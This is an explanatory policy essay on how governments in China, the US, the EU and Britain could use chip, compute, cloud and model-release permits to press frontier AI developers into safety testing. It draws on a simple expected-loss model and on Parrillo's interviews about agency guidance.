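# Using compute and model-release permits to make AI developers follow safety guidance

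## Permits, guidance and who controls them in AI

When a firm needs a permit, regulators sometimes use it to make the firm do things that no law spells out. In China, for example, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the general public must file it with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and wait for a filing number. The regulator set this rule in its own *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), known in English as the Interim Measures. Under it, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm in line with "relevant state provisions". According to the Guangzhou government's guide for local applicants, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, they must also submit the keywords the service will block, a set of test questions, and two test accounts, one with additional moderation and one without. The Interim Measures don't mention a keyword list. Provincial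 officials then test the model. If it fails, the company revises its papers or the model based on their feedback and applies again. A lawyer could perhaps argue either way about whether "relevant state provisions" covers all of this, but few applicants will want to test the question because they need the filing number.

Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) need many official permissions, including for chips, buildings, electricity and, in some countries, the launch of a model. Governments want these firms to run safety tests, admit outside auditors and release risky models in stages, but have put only some of that into law. An official who cannot order a test but can delay a licence could use the threat of delay to press a developer to run the test.

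### The terms

A permit is any official permission a firm needs before it can act, whether it is called a licence, an approval, an allocation or a clearance. Guidance is what a regulator says it wants firms to do, without the force of law. It can be a long published document or a remark at the end of a meeting, and it may set a deadline. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Outside audits were also part of an accord that the heads of the large AI companies signed with President Trump in September, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes that accord as voluntary. The December deadline is also guidance unless a statute backs it.

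A formal condition is a requirement that a regulator writes into a permit using a legal power to do so. Informal leverage is pressure on a developer to follow guidance because the regulator has discretion over its permit, not because the law requires it. Linkage is using a permit granted for one purpose to get a developer to act in a certain way on a different matter.

In a hypothetical case, a firm called Larkfield has built a model, and a regulator wants outside testers to spend three weeks checking whether the model will help a beginner break into a hospital's computers.

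Suppose first that the legislature has passed a law requiring every developer of such a model to run the test before release. Larkfield then has a legal duty to run the test, even if it wants nothing from the regulator. If it doesn't, the regulator has to prove the breach, and a court can fine the firm.

In another case, that law does not exist, but Larkfield needs a release licence, and the licensing statute lets the regulator attach safety conditions. Clause 7 of the licence requires the test, which makes it a formal condition. A breach puts the licence at risk, but Larkfield can read the clause and argue in court that it exceeds the regulator's powers.

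In the last version, the licence has no clause 7. The statute lets the regulator grant or refuse licences at its discretion, and an official mentions at a meeting that applications tend to move faster when the firm has already run the hospital test. Larkfield runs it, with the same testers, at the same hospital and over the same three weeks as in the other versions. If the firm had declined and waited, it would have had very little to take to court, because nobody had refused it anything or ordered it to do anything.

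Linkage can occur in any of these cases. Suppose Larkfield needs a permit to draw cooling water for a data centre, and the water authority delays it until the firm runs the hacking test. The authority is using its power over water to influence what the firm does about software. It could convey the condition through a hint or a written clause.

Real arrangements are less clear-cut than Larkfield's. In China the law requires a security assessment, but the first detailed account of what it should cover came from a technical document of February 2024. *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, a policy brief by 贾 from a Tsinghua University research centre, describes that document as not mandatory but an important reference for the authorities when they judge how safe a service is. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and its sister body for standards then issued a national standard with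 nearly the same title as the technical document, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It carries the prefix GB/T, which China gives to recommended standards, and more than half of its pages are an annex on how to do the assessment. A firm may formally ignore a recommended standard, but it probably won't if the officials reviewing its application use that standard to judge it.

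### What makes a permit scarce

A permit gives the regulator leverage over a firm only if the firm can't easily get what the permit provides some other way. A legal ban, a physical shortage or a queue can make the alternatives difficult.

The simplest bar is a legal one. The law forbids a firm to use something without permission, even though it exists and the firm could use it tomorrow. Sometimes a private company enforces such a bar instead of an official. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, a note on the filing rules by two lawyers, 解 and 赵 (2023), recounts how a leading app store operator announced in July 2023 that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services in China. The operator, which had its own business in the country to protect, told the apps' developers that they lacked the licences they needed to operate there.

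In a physical shortage, there isn't enough of something for everyone who wants it, and whoever controls the supply can choose who gets it. A regulator can't end such a shortage just by signing an order, as it can with a legal bar. The usual example in AI is compute, the processing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why a government can withhold compute but not much else. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models without depriving others of them. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can exclude a buyer, and a small number of firms dominate key steps in designing and making them. Large clusters are also hard to hide, because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of power, and computing power is easy to measure,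 so a regulator can tell roughly how much a firm has.

When applicants queue for a permit, all of them may eventually get one, but they have to wait. This often happens with grid connections, where a company can own the land and the building and still wait years for electricity. Paperwork can cause delays too. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), Beijing officials said at a press conference in February 2026 that the average filing time for a large model in the city had fallen to two months, and they credited one-on-one guidance for applicants. The length of the wait therefore depends on officials and on how closely a firm works with them, and two months is a long delay when a rival may release its next model within weeks.

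### The permissions and who holds them

Export controls bar goods, software or technology from going abroad, or to foreign nationals, without a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department grants the licences for advanced AI chips. The company selling the chips is usually the applicant, so the department has only indirect leverage over AI developers, except those that want to build data centres overseas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to add stricter controls to the year-end defence bill. The push follows a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia and Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

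**Models going abroad.** The Commerce Department can also apply export controls to software. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

**Sites and electricity.** No single body controls sites and electricity for data centres. In the United States, towns, counties and states decide whether a data centre may be built, utilities and grid operators connect it, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees interstate transmission. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, counts over 40 ballot measures restricting data centres that voters passed in the November elections. It also covers a bill that the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance on 9 November, which would change federal permitting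 and have the commission protect ratepayers from the costs of data centres. These bodies deal with land use, water and electricity bills, and none of them has the job of judging whether a model is safe. Any attempt to use a site or a power connection to get a model tested would therefore be linkage.

**Publicly funded compute.** Some governments subsidise access to chips and choose who benefits. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization gives "compute vouchers" to firms working in the city that rent processing power from unrelated suppliers, along with vouchers for calls to other companies' models and for training data (*上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知*, 2026). This is the weakest item on the list because, although a start-up may be unable to train a model without a voucher, a rich company can pay full price.

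**Permission to place a model on a market** is the permission most closely related to safety, and only some countries have it.

### The law in late 2026

The United States has no general law requiring a licence to train or release a model. An executive order of 2 June sets up what the law firm Paul Weiss summarises as a voluntary 30-day process for reviewing very capable models before release. A model that meets certain benchmarks becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer then works with the government and chosen partners on security. The benchmarks will be classified and may never be public, so a developer would have to learn from officials whether its model meets them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the government previews the model before any of those partners.

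People disagree about whether the government has begun approving model releases. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, sees such a practice taking shape, citing OpenAI's decision to limit a launch at the government's request. A White House official told Axios that the administration had given no approval, because none is necessary. The official appears to be right about the law. Congress is only now considering bills that would create a power to block models.

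The European Union doesn't require developers to get a licence first either. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties, through its AI Office, only since 2 August 2026. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) explains that the office can now demand documents and information (Article 91 of the Act), evaluate a model and obtain access to it for that purpose (Article 92), order corrective measures, including taking the model off the market (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; Stan (2026) also gives these two figures in *The EU can now inspect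 AI models, block market access*. The Act covers companies from outside the EU if they supply the European market. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Developers don't need a permit from the Commission before launch, but the Commission can take away their market access afterwards. A company with many European customers may fear that as much as being refused a permit. Each of these powers is set out in an article of the Act, so the European arrangement is closest to the first version of the Larkfield case. Informal leverage would begin if an official hinted at an evaluation to get something the Act doesn't require.

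China requires some generative AI services to file or register before launch. Article 17 of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s Interim Measures applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, a phrase broad enough to cover most chatbots for the general public. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, describes current practice. Services file with the national office, while apps that only call a model someone else has already filed complete a lighter registration with the local office. The Guangzhou government's guide does not require a security assessment report for this registration. By 31 October 2026, China had 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps, including 133 filings and 224 registrations from the previous two months. Every live app must display the name of the model it uses and its number.

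A filing is not formally a licence, and the Interim Measures cover administrative licences separately, in Article 23. In Guangzhou, though, the filing process is hard to distinguish from licensing. The provincial office reviews the papers and tests the model, the national office does both again, and a company that fails this second round has to start over. The authorities can suspend the service of a provider that breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, and they can have a non-compliant foreign service blocked by technical means. These rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China. Under Article 2, a company that develops a model and keeps it in-house falls outside the Interim Measures, however capable the model is.

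## How control of a permit changes a firm's decision

Larkfield, the invented developer in the hospital example, ran its hacking test because of an official's remark. Whether a real firm in that position would follow the guidance depends on what compliance costs and what the firm expects to lose by ignoring it.

### The firm's sum

Suppose following the guidance costs the firm c, which covers the testers' fees, its own engineers' time and any sales it misses during testing. Over some period, say a quarter, the firm earns V with the permit and U without it. U is the firm's outside option, which might be sales in countries where it needs no permit or income from older models already on the market. The regulator notices non-compliance with probability d and, if it does, refuses the permit with probability r.

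A firm that follows the guidance and gets its permit ends up with V − c. A firm that ignores the guidance has a d × r chance of ending up with only U, and otherwise it gets V and has spent nothing. On average, then, ignoring the guidance costs d × r × (V − U). A firm that cares only about its average return will follow the guidance when

c < d × r × (V − U)

Suppose Larkfield expects $2.0 billion a quarter with the licence and $0.5 billion without it (these numbers are invented). It thinks there is a 60% chance that the regulator will notice if it skips the test, and a 50% chance that the regulator will then refuse the licence. Skipping the test therefore carries a 30% chance of losing $1.5 billion, or an expected loss of $0.45 billion. Larkfield will follow the guidance only if doing so costs less than that.

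If a large foreign market opens up and U rises to $1.5 billion, the expected loss drops to $0.15 billion and Larkfield ignores both pieces of guidance, even though the licence still brings in $2.0 billion and the regulator is as determined as before. A permit can therefore bring in a lot of revenue and still give the regulator little leverage, because the firm stands to lose only the gap between V and U. Firms can also narrow the gap on purpose by moving work abroad or, when the permit is for chips, by finding substitutes for the compute they can't buy.

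The regulator can influence a firm by delaying a licence, without refusing it. If Larkfield is certain that skipping the test will delay its licence by 18 days in a 90-day quarter, it expects to lose a fifth of $1.5 billion, or $0.3 billion, and will follow any guidance that costs less than that. A certain delay of 27 days would cost it as much, on average, as a 30% chance of losing the whole quarter. Many officials who would never dare to refuse a licence would willingly send the applicant another round of questions. If a rival launches during the delay and keeps the customers, the loss is larger than this calculation shows. In the American cases of 2026, the length of the government's delays therefore matters as well as whether it ever refused a model.

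This calculation holds only if every firm that follows the guidance gets its permit. If the regulator turns down 20% of compliant applicants, compliance only cuts Larkfield's risk from 30% to 20%, which is worth $0.15 billion rather than $0.45 billion. An erratic regulator therefore has less leverage than a predictable one, even if firms fear it more. The calculation also leaves out fear of bankruptcy. A start-up that would go bankrupt without the permit may pay more than its expected loss to avoid that risk.

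Also, d and r are the firm's own estimates, so an official's remark can work as a threat only if the firm takes it seriously, whether or not the official meant it as one.

The same inequality applies to linkage, where the guidance has no connection with the permit. For example, V could be the value of cooling water and c the cost of a hacking test. The lack of connection probably affects r, since a water authority would struggle to explain in court or to the press why it turned down a data centre over software.

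### When a refusal is credible

Refusing a permit also has drawbacks for the regulator. The firm may sue or complain to politicians, and its customers, who may include the government, may be angry. Granting the permit anyway has drawbacks too, because the untested model goes on sale and other firms learn that they can ignore the guidance. A threat to refuse is credible only if refusing would hurt the regulator less than granting the permit. If refusing would hurt it more, a firm that understands the regulator's position will set r close to zero, and the size of V − U will then have little effect on the firm's decision.

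A harsher penalty can therefore be a weaker threat. Suppose the regulator threatens to bar Larkfield's model for a full year instead of a quarter, which raises the stake to $6.0 billion. If Larkfield puts the chance that the regulator would do this at 5%, its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.05 × $6.0 billion, or $0.18 billion, which is less than it would lose from the certain 18-day delay.

*When Agencies Go Nuclear* (Daniels, 2012) examines this problem in other industries. It uses the term "regulatory nuke" for a power that can devastate its target, or do wide damage to society, and that is politically impossible to use except in extreme situations. The article draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how states bargain with nuclear weapons they hope never to use. When Daniels wrote, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had never revoked a commercial broadcaster's licence over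 the content of its broadcasts. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can veto permits to dredge or fill wetlands, and did so 13 times between 1972 and 2010. The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues those permits, processed more than 1.3 million applications between 1988 and 2010.

Agencies rarely use their power to withdraw permits or funding, often because the penalty looks out of proportion to the offence and hurts people who had no part in it. If the government cut off a university's federal money because of discrimination in one department, laboratories across the campus would lose their grants. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had more than 28,000 employees, collapsed after prosecutors indicted it over shredded documents. Targets may also have powerful friends, as broadcasters certainly do. The longer an agency goes without using such a power, the more extraordinary it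 would seem to start. A ban on a widely used AI model would at least hurt bystanders, since every company that had built a product on the model would lose access to it.

Daniels thinks such powers still matter. As a law student, he learned that he would almost never meet an EPA veto, but within months of starting practice he faced the threat of one in the wetlands case. That threat drove the whole dispute, which ended in a negotiated deal. He also cites Yale Law School, which had long kept military recruiters out of its hiring programme because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. Congress then let the Defense Department cut off all of a university's federal funding if any part of it barred recruiters. Yale stood to lose about $300 million a year, little of which went to the law school. The school sued, lost, and admitted the recruiters in 2007.

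These cases show that a threat can work without anyone carrying it out, but not how often. A threat made in a meeting leaves little trace if the firm gives in, and even less if the firm ignores it and nothing happens, so nobody has a count of failures to compare with the successes. The government's position in Yale's case was also unusually strong, because Congress had written the penalty into law and the courts upheld it, yet the school still held out for years.

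Daniels sets out a game with four moves. The agency decides whether to threaten, the firm complies or defies, the agency carries out the threat or backs down, and the firm may retaliate. Each side considers the later moves before making its own. Retaliation is a real danger for agencies. Daniels says that when an agency uses a drastic power, or even threatens to, Congress or the courts often take the power away or limit it. An agency may even be worse off for having such a power if everyone expects it to back down. The Internal Revenue Service was so reluctant to strip charities of their tax exemption that Congress gave it other penalties to use.

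Schelling's answer was to make the threat harder to abandon, for example by staking one's reputation on it, handing the decision to someone more determined, or setting a tripwire that triggers the response. A regulator could do something similar with permits by announcing that it will not decide any application until it has the test results. The official handling Larkfield's application then never has to choose to refuse it, because without the results the application stays pending. But the firmer and more public the announcement is, the more it looks like a formal condition, which gives a court more reason to ask what legal authority the regulator has to impose it.

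### Licensing and the alternatives

A regulator that wants safer models could also ban some practices outright, or punish firms afterwards. Givati (2014), in *Game Theory and the Structure of Administrative Law*, compares four ways for an agency to decide what firms may do. The agency can issue a general rule, judge each case after the firm has acted (adjudication), adjudicate but also offer advance rulings, which firms may request before acting, or require every firm to apply for a licence before acting.

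Firms know in advance what a rule requires, but the rule treats them more or less alike, and the agency usually knows less about their circumstances than they do. In Givati's main example, the EPA is considering a ban on a polluting production technology. Some firms would switch to a cleaner one, while others would build their plants in another country and take the jobs with them. The agency can't tell in advance how a particular firm would respond.

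If the agency waits to judge each plant until it is running, it will have the details, but two problems arise. A firm can't move a finished plant abroad, so the agency will be tempted to rule strictly and make the firm refit it. Some firms will expect this and build abroad from the start. Givati calls this the holdup problem. In other cases, refitting would be so expensive that a strict ruling would close the plant, so the agency lets it run to avoid that. Firms expect this too, and they hurry to build. This is the leniency problem. Advance rulings help only with holdup, because a firm that expects leniency has no reason to ask for one.

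A licence deals with both, since the agency has to decide before the firm builds anything and has the firm's details when deciding. But every firm must apply, including those for which the decision would have been the same either way, which costs money and slows everyone down. Givati therefore recommends licences only in some cases. If nearly all firms would react well to a ban, the agency should just issue the ban, and if nearly all would react badly, it should issue a rule allowing the practice. Licensing works best when the agency wants to allow the practice for enough firms to justify an office to handle applications, but not for so many that the office is overwhelmed. For more firms than that, judging cases afterwards, with advance rulings on request, works better. He concludes that American agencies use licensing less than they should.

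Leniency looks like the more serious of the two problems for AI models. Once thousands of businesses depend on a model, it is hard for a regulator to order its developer to withdraw it. The European Commission could well face this difficulty because its strongest powers over models apply after launch, whereas a regulator that licenses models before release would avoid it.

But Givati's argument depends on the licence being a commitment, so that the firm can invest without worrying that the agency will change its mind. Informal leverage involves no such commitment. If one hint works, the official can give another next month, when Larkfield has spent a further billion dollars on data centres it can't move. Its outside option will be worse by then, so it will put up with more. If developers expect this, they have the same reason to build elsewhere as the firms in the EPA example. Givati's argument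 therefore supports conditions written into the licence more than it supports hints.

### What firms and officials told Parrillo

The best evidence on whether firms behave this way comes from the interviews in Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), which examines why American firms so often follow guidance that doesn't bind them. Parrillo spoke to 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each and without a fixed list of questions. About a quarter worked for federal agencies, nearly half worked in industry, and most of the rest came from campaign groups and unions. They covered eight regulatory fields, with the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each accounting for about a quarter of the interviewees. He found them by chain referral, starting with well-connected people around the Administrative Conference of the United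 States, a federal body that advises on how agencies work, and asking each for further names.

Interviewing people who know a system is a good way to learn how it works, but it can't show what share of firms comply, and it provides no values for d or r. People recommended as experts on guidance may also take it more seriously than the average manager does. Of the 100 people he interviewed from outside government, 58 were former agency officials.

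Parrillo found that firms often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, though not everywhere, and that a need for prior approval is one of the main reasons. He names four things that make the pressure stronger, and they fit the inequality well:

- how much the approval matters to the firm, which corresponds to V − U;
- how unsure the firm is of getting approval if it doesn't follow the guidance, which corresponds to r;
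- how much it would cost to apply again after a refusal, which a fuller version of the sum would add to V − U;
- how free the agency is to delay.

Drugs are the clearest case. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and the studies needed for approval can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The general counsel of the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline told Parrillo that if the FDA says "jump", you ask "how high?" A trade association official said that companies follow even draft guidance with almost no exceptions. According to a former FDA official, a company that proposes to do something different will often hear that it may, but that the change will be "a review issue", which means it will find out whether the FDA objects only after it has paid for the studies. Industry lawyers have an interest in describing the agency as overbearing, but advocates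 at Public Citizen, a consumer group that often criticises the FDA for being too soft, agreed that the agency has high leverage before approval and said that problems with compliance start afterwards.

Carmakers need an EPA certificate that a new model meets emission standards before they can ship it. A former senior EPA official explained that carmakers follow the certifying office's instructions partly because the office controls how long the decision takes. A company could sue over a delay of around five years, but not over a delay of a year or two, which is long enough for a competitor to get ahead. In AI, a competitor could get ahead during a much shorter delay.

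Prior approval also raises d. Parrillo cites the legal scholar Ashutosh Bhagwat, who points out that applicants have to hand over information that an inspector would otherwise have to find. Parrillo interviewed a lawyer who represents clients before both the EPA's pesticide office and OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. People often remark that OSHA has so few inspectors that it can visit each employer only about once every seventy years. The lawyer said that the pesticide office has even less enforcement capacity for its size but has close relations with the companies it regulates because they need its approval to sell anything. OSHA has nothing comparable, and Parrillo found that employers other than large firms were less likely to follow its guidance.

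The inequality treats a firm as a single decision-maker, but Parrillo says a firm is a "they". In drug companies, the people who deal with the FDA are mostly regulatory affairs staff with a background in science or engineering, and their value to the company is their good relationship with the agency. One former FDA lawyer said that these staff see disagreement with the agency as failure and treat guidance as law, even when the company's own lawyers tell them it isn't. If that is right, a company may follow guidance that costs more than the expected loss from ignoring it, because nobody compared the two.

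Parrillo also disagrees with the best-known earlier account, a 1992 article by the law professor Robert Anthony, which held that agencies often mean to coerce firms while pretending that their guidance is optional. Parrillo's evidence suggests that most of the pressure comes from how Congress designed the schemes. An applicant that badly needs an approval will look for any sign of what the agency wants, whether or not anyone there is trying to frighten it. The official who made the remark to Larkfield may have been describing only how the queue works.

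### After the grant

A regulator can lose its leverage on the day it grants a permit, and pesticides are the best example. Before the EPA registers a new product, the manufacturer will do whatever the agency asks. Most registrations are permanent. The EPA reviews them every fifteen years, but cancelling one takes a long, separate proceeding. An EPA official told Parrillo that the manufacturer starts out "on the outside looking in" and, once it has the registration, can answer new requests with "thanks, we're not interested". In the inequality, r has then fallen almost to zero, because the regulator can no longer just wait and has to act to take the registration away.

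A permit that expires should restore the regulator's leverage, but less so if the old permit stays in force during renewal. Pulp and paper mills need a new air pollution permit every five years. If a mill applies on time and in good faith, its old permit remains valid until the new one arrives, so it keeps earning V during any delay. The former EPA official said that mills push back at the agency in a way that carmakers don't dare to. The organisations that certify farms as organic are somewhere between the two. Their accreditation from the Department of Agriculture also runs for five years and continues while they wait for renewal, and the department gives them time to correct any faults it finds. But it can fine them in the meantime, and a warning brings bad publicity. They complain about some of the guidance but follow it.

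The power to revoke a permit has a similar effect to requiring renewal, as long as the regulator can use it fairly easily. But full revocation is often a drastic step that agencies rarely take. Renewal is easier for the regulator because the renewal date arrives without anyone having to start a dispute.

The firm's next application may be the most reliable way to restore leverage. Suppose Larkfield already has its licence, can't lose it, and is due to apply for another model's licence in six months. If it thinks that ignoring guidance today carries the same 30% risk of a refusal then, it has nearly as much at stake as before, with a small reduction for the delay. If it thinks that the officials will probably have moved on or forgotten, and puts the risk at 15%, the stake is about $0.22 billion. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, so those that need permission for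 each release will always have another application coming up soon. A company that wants a permit for a single data centre is more like the pesticide maker.

Several of Parrillo's interviewees described firms that consider their next application even when deciding matters that need no approval. The FDA used guidance to get makers of antibiotics to stop promoting some of them for making farm animals grow faster, although no approval depended on it. A campaigner who followed the episode said that the companies went along partly because they needed the FDA's goodwill for other products, and partly because they expected a binding rule to follow. In banking, one agency will use its own approvals to back up another. A former official at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recalled that when a bank disagreed with the bureau's demands, a different regulator said it would not let the bank grow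 until it settled.

Some people doubt that the fear of retaliation is justified. A former senior federal official told Parrillo that the FDA staff who review new drugs usually don't know when a company is in a dispute with the agency's enforcement staff, and have approved important products during such disputes. The chief regulatory officer of a large maker of medical devices said that retaliation was rare and, when it happened, mostly unconscious. But both also said that companies worry about it, and the worry is enough to change what they do. For pollution permits, there is some harder evidence that the worry has a basis. Parrillo cites a statistical study by Christopher Decker of permits in six states between 1990 and 1998, which found that companies with cleaner enforcement records got their permits faster, other things being equal. Officials might have been rewarding good behaviour,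 or companies that run clean plants might also fill in their forms properly.

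## The case for using permits to secure compliance

Some researchers want governments to use this kind of pressure deliberately. They think that writing rules and fining firms that break them is too slow and too weak for frontier AI, and that developers' need for chips and markets gives governments a better tool. Most of their arguments support written permit conditions at least as well as they support hints from officials. The main exception is an argument about speed, which the law professor Tim Wu made for other industries long before frontier models existed.

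### Acting before release

To make a binding rule, an American agency must usually publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, and it needs a lot of evidence early on. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) argues that this process suits new technologies badly, because the chance to regulate them may be gone before the evidence arrives. No powerful coalition opposed restrictions on fracking and e-cigarettes when they were new, but once they had become big businesses, restrictions might no longer have been possible even if the evidence justified them. The article proposes a moratorium, during which the agency would organise experiments and then base its rules on the results.

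AI developers move faster than either of those industries. If a regulator spends three years writing a rule about tests for hospital hacking, Larkfield may have released half a dozen models by the time the rule takes effect, and the test it names may be useless.

Some harms are also impossible to undo. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall a stolen copy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. He wants scrutiny to start before training, since someone could steal a dangerous model that its developer never meant to release.

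These are good reasons to make developers get permission first, but not to leave the requirement unwritten. A moratorium is a legal ban, and clause 7 of Larkfield's licence would keep an untested model off the market at least as well as a remark at a meeting. The case for the remark is strongest when there is no such clause and no time to pass a law that would allow one. An American official who thinks a dangerous model is coming out next month can't wait for Congress, and may have no leverage except a permit the developer needs for some other reason.

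### Fines and what Britain could withhold

A company that releases a risky model keeps the profits if all goes well, while other people bear most of the harm if it doesn't. A fine can correct this only if it is large enough. Larkfield earns $8 billion a year with its licence, so the European maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $240 million. A 30% chance of paying that costs Larkfield $72 million on average, about a sixth of the $450 million average loss it faced by risking its licence. No fine would be large enough for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it has.

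But legislators choose how large fines are. An online paper on how Britain might get AI companies to obey a future AI law suggests a maximum fine equal to the estimated cost of training the company's largest model, whether or not the company has released it. The government was drafting a bill when the paper was written, but had not introduced one by September 2026. If Larkfield's largest model cost $1.5 billion to train, the maximum fine would equal what Larkfield would lose from three months without the licence. So the complaint that fines are too small is a reason for bigger fines as well as for permits.

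The same paper rates a dozen ways of encouraging compliance, both for how viable they are and for how much they would change what companies do. Three of them involve permission or access:

- **Blocking a model's release in Britain** gets "medium" for viability, because people could still reach the model through a VPN, which hides the country they are in. It gets "high" for effect, because the company would lose a significant amount of income.
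- **Priority access to national resources**, such as the health data in UK Biobank or British data centres, also gets "medium" for viability. The government could cut a company off from cloud services but would struggle to make it delete data it already held. The effect is "low", because these resources probably aren't worth much to AI companies.
- **Faster approvals** get "low" for viability, because a quick approval is worth nothing to a company that can release its model without one. The effect is "medium", since companies that do need approval probably care a lot about speed.

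Fines, personal liability for executives and exclusion from public contracts all score "high" on both counts.

The ratings are one writer's judgements, but they fit the inequality. Britain is a small market, so a company that can sell everywhere else has a good outside option. The writer worries that harsh penalties would drive companies out of Britain, and thinks only the United States could stop today's leading developers from releasing a model anywhere. In China, where public chatbots have to wait for a filing number, faster approval would be worth much more.

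Nearly all of this assumes a statute and penalties for breaking it. The exception is a set of rewards for companies that do more than the law requires, which the writer favours because AI legislation will probably be vague. If officials can decide which companies have done enough to go to the front of the queue, they can reward them for following guidance that isn't law. This leverage would be informal, even though a statute had set up the queue.

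### Belfield's exchange of chips for oversight

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would use permits earlier, when a developer is gathering the chips for a training run. A company that refused oversight would lose "the privilege of accumulating the vast amount of state-of-the-art chips" that such a run needs.

The scheme would cover companies planning to train a model with more than a set amount of compute. Belfield would start the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. That is about five times his figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The threshold would rise over time so that it applied only to a few of the largest models. Otherwise, it would cover more and more ordinary companies as chips got cheaper. He expects regulators to deal with five to ten of the world's biggest firms, each starting such a training run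 once or twice a year. Compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, and he accepts that regulating capabilities would be more direct.

Oversight would grow in stages. Companies would begin by telling the government about their planned training runs, security, large data centres and the results of their own safety tests. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment before training, and eventually they might need approval. Independent testers would examine the finished model, and the regulator could block its release or require more tests and safeguards. Auditors would also look for secret training runs, for example by sending coded queries to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an unreported run.

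Belfield gives several reasons why companies would take part. Advanced chips are in short supply and go out of date within months or years, so a company can't stockpile them and then ignore the regulator. It has to keep coming back, much as a developer does when every new model needs a licence. He also thinks that oversight would cost little compared with a training run, and that companies already assess a run's risks when they plan it.

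Developers would also have few places to go to avoid needing a permit. Belfield proposes an international agreement under which countries without a certified system of oversight couldn't import large quantities of the most advanced chips. The countries that make the chips could enforce this because many production steps each depend on one to three companies. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods covered by the main group of nuclear exporters. The key chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the agreement would need only a few active members.

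If all this worked, c would be small, the outside option would be poor and the regulator's leverage would return with each generation of chips. Belfield acknowledges that the proposal could fail if companies smuggled chips, countries built their own, or developers learned to train good models with less compute or across many sites. He says it would be much less compelling if larger training runs stopped producing better models. He also discusses building some of the limits into the chips themselves.

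This is a strong argument for permits, but only for those whose conditions are written down. Under such a permit, the company would know the threshold, what its risk assessment must contain and when it needs approval. The United States would have to pass a law to create one, because its chip licences cover exports and an American company doesn't need a licence to buy chips for use at home.

Writing the permit into law wouldn't remove all the informal leverage, though. Someone would have to decide when to raise the threshold and whether a training run was safe enough to approve. If the statute set no criteria for those decisions, an official could still tell Larkfield that applications go more smoothly after a hospital test.

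### Cloud providers as gatekeepers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which could refuse to serve them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving these companies a formal role in AI regulation. It compares this role to those of airlines, which check passengers' identities and turn some away, and banks, which have to look for money laundering.

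A cloud company would protect models from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, check who its customers are and some of what they are doing, and restrict service for customers who break the rules. For instance, it might refuse to rent chips to a developer without the required licence, or shut down an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm.

How well this works depends on what the cloud provider can see. Heim and colleagues think the provider could probably tell from billing records and basic hardware data whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute it has used. But the provider can't tell whether the customer ran a particular safety test unless it can see the customer's code and data. It might catch Larkfield training an unreported model, but it wouldn't notice that Larkfield had skipped the hospital test. In the inequality, d would therefore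 rise for secret training runs but stay the same for much of the guidance that regulators care about. Heim and colleagues hope that further research will let customers prove things like having run a test without revealing their data.

The provider also has to be willing to act. Some leading developers own their data centres, and others have close partnerships with the companies that own them. A cloud company would lose a lot of money by cutting off its most important customer, so the customer may not believe the threat. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a developer's own data centres, so that it couldn't avoid them by calling its use internal, but the developer would then be policing itself. They also warn that developers could move to countries with weaker oversight unless enough governments adopted the scheme.

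The United States had begun to build part of this system. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the record-keeping to American customers and add verification and enforcement. Belfield's proposal later in 2024 combined the reporting with audits of data centres. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

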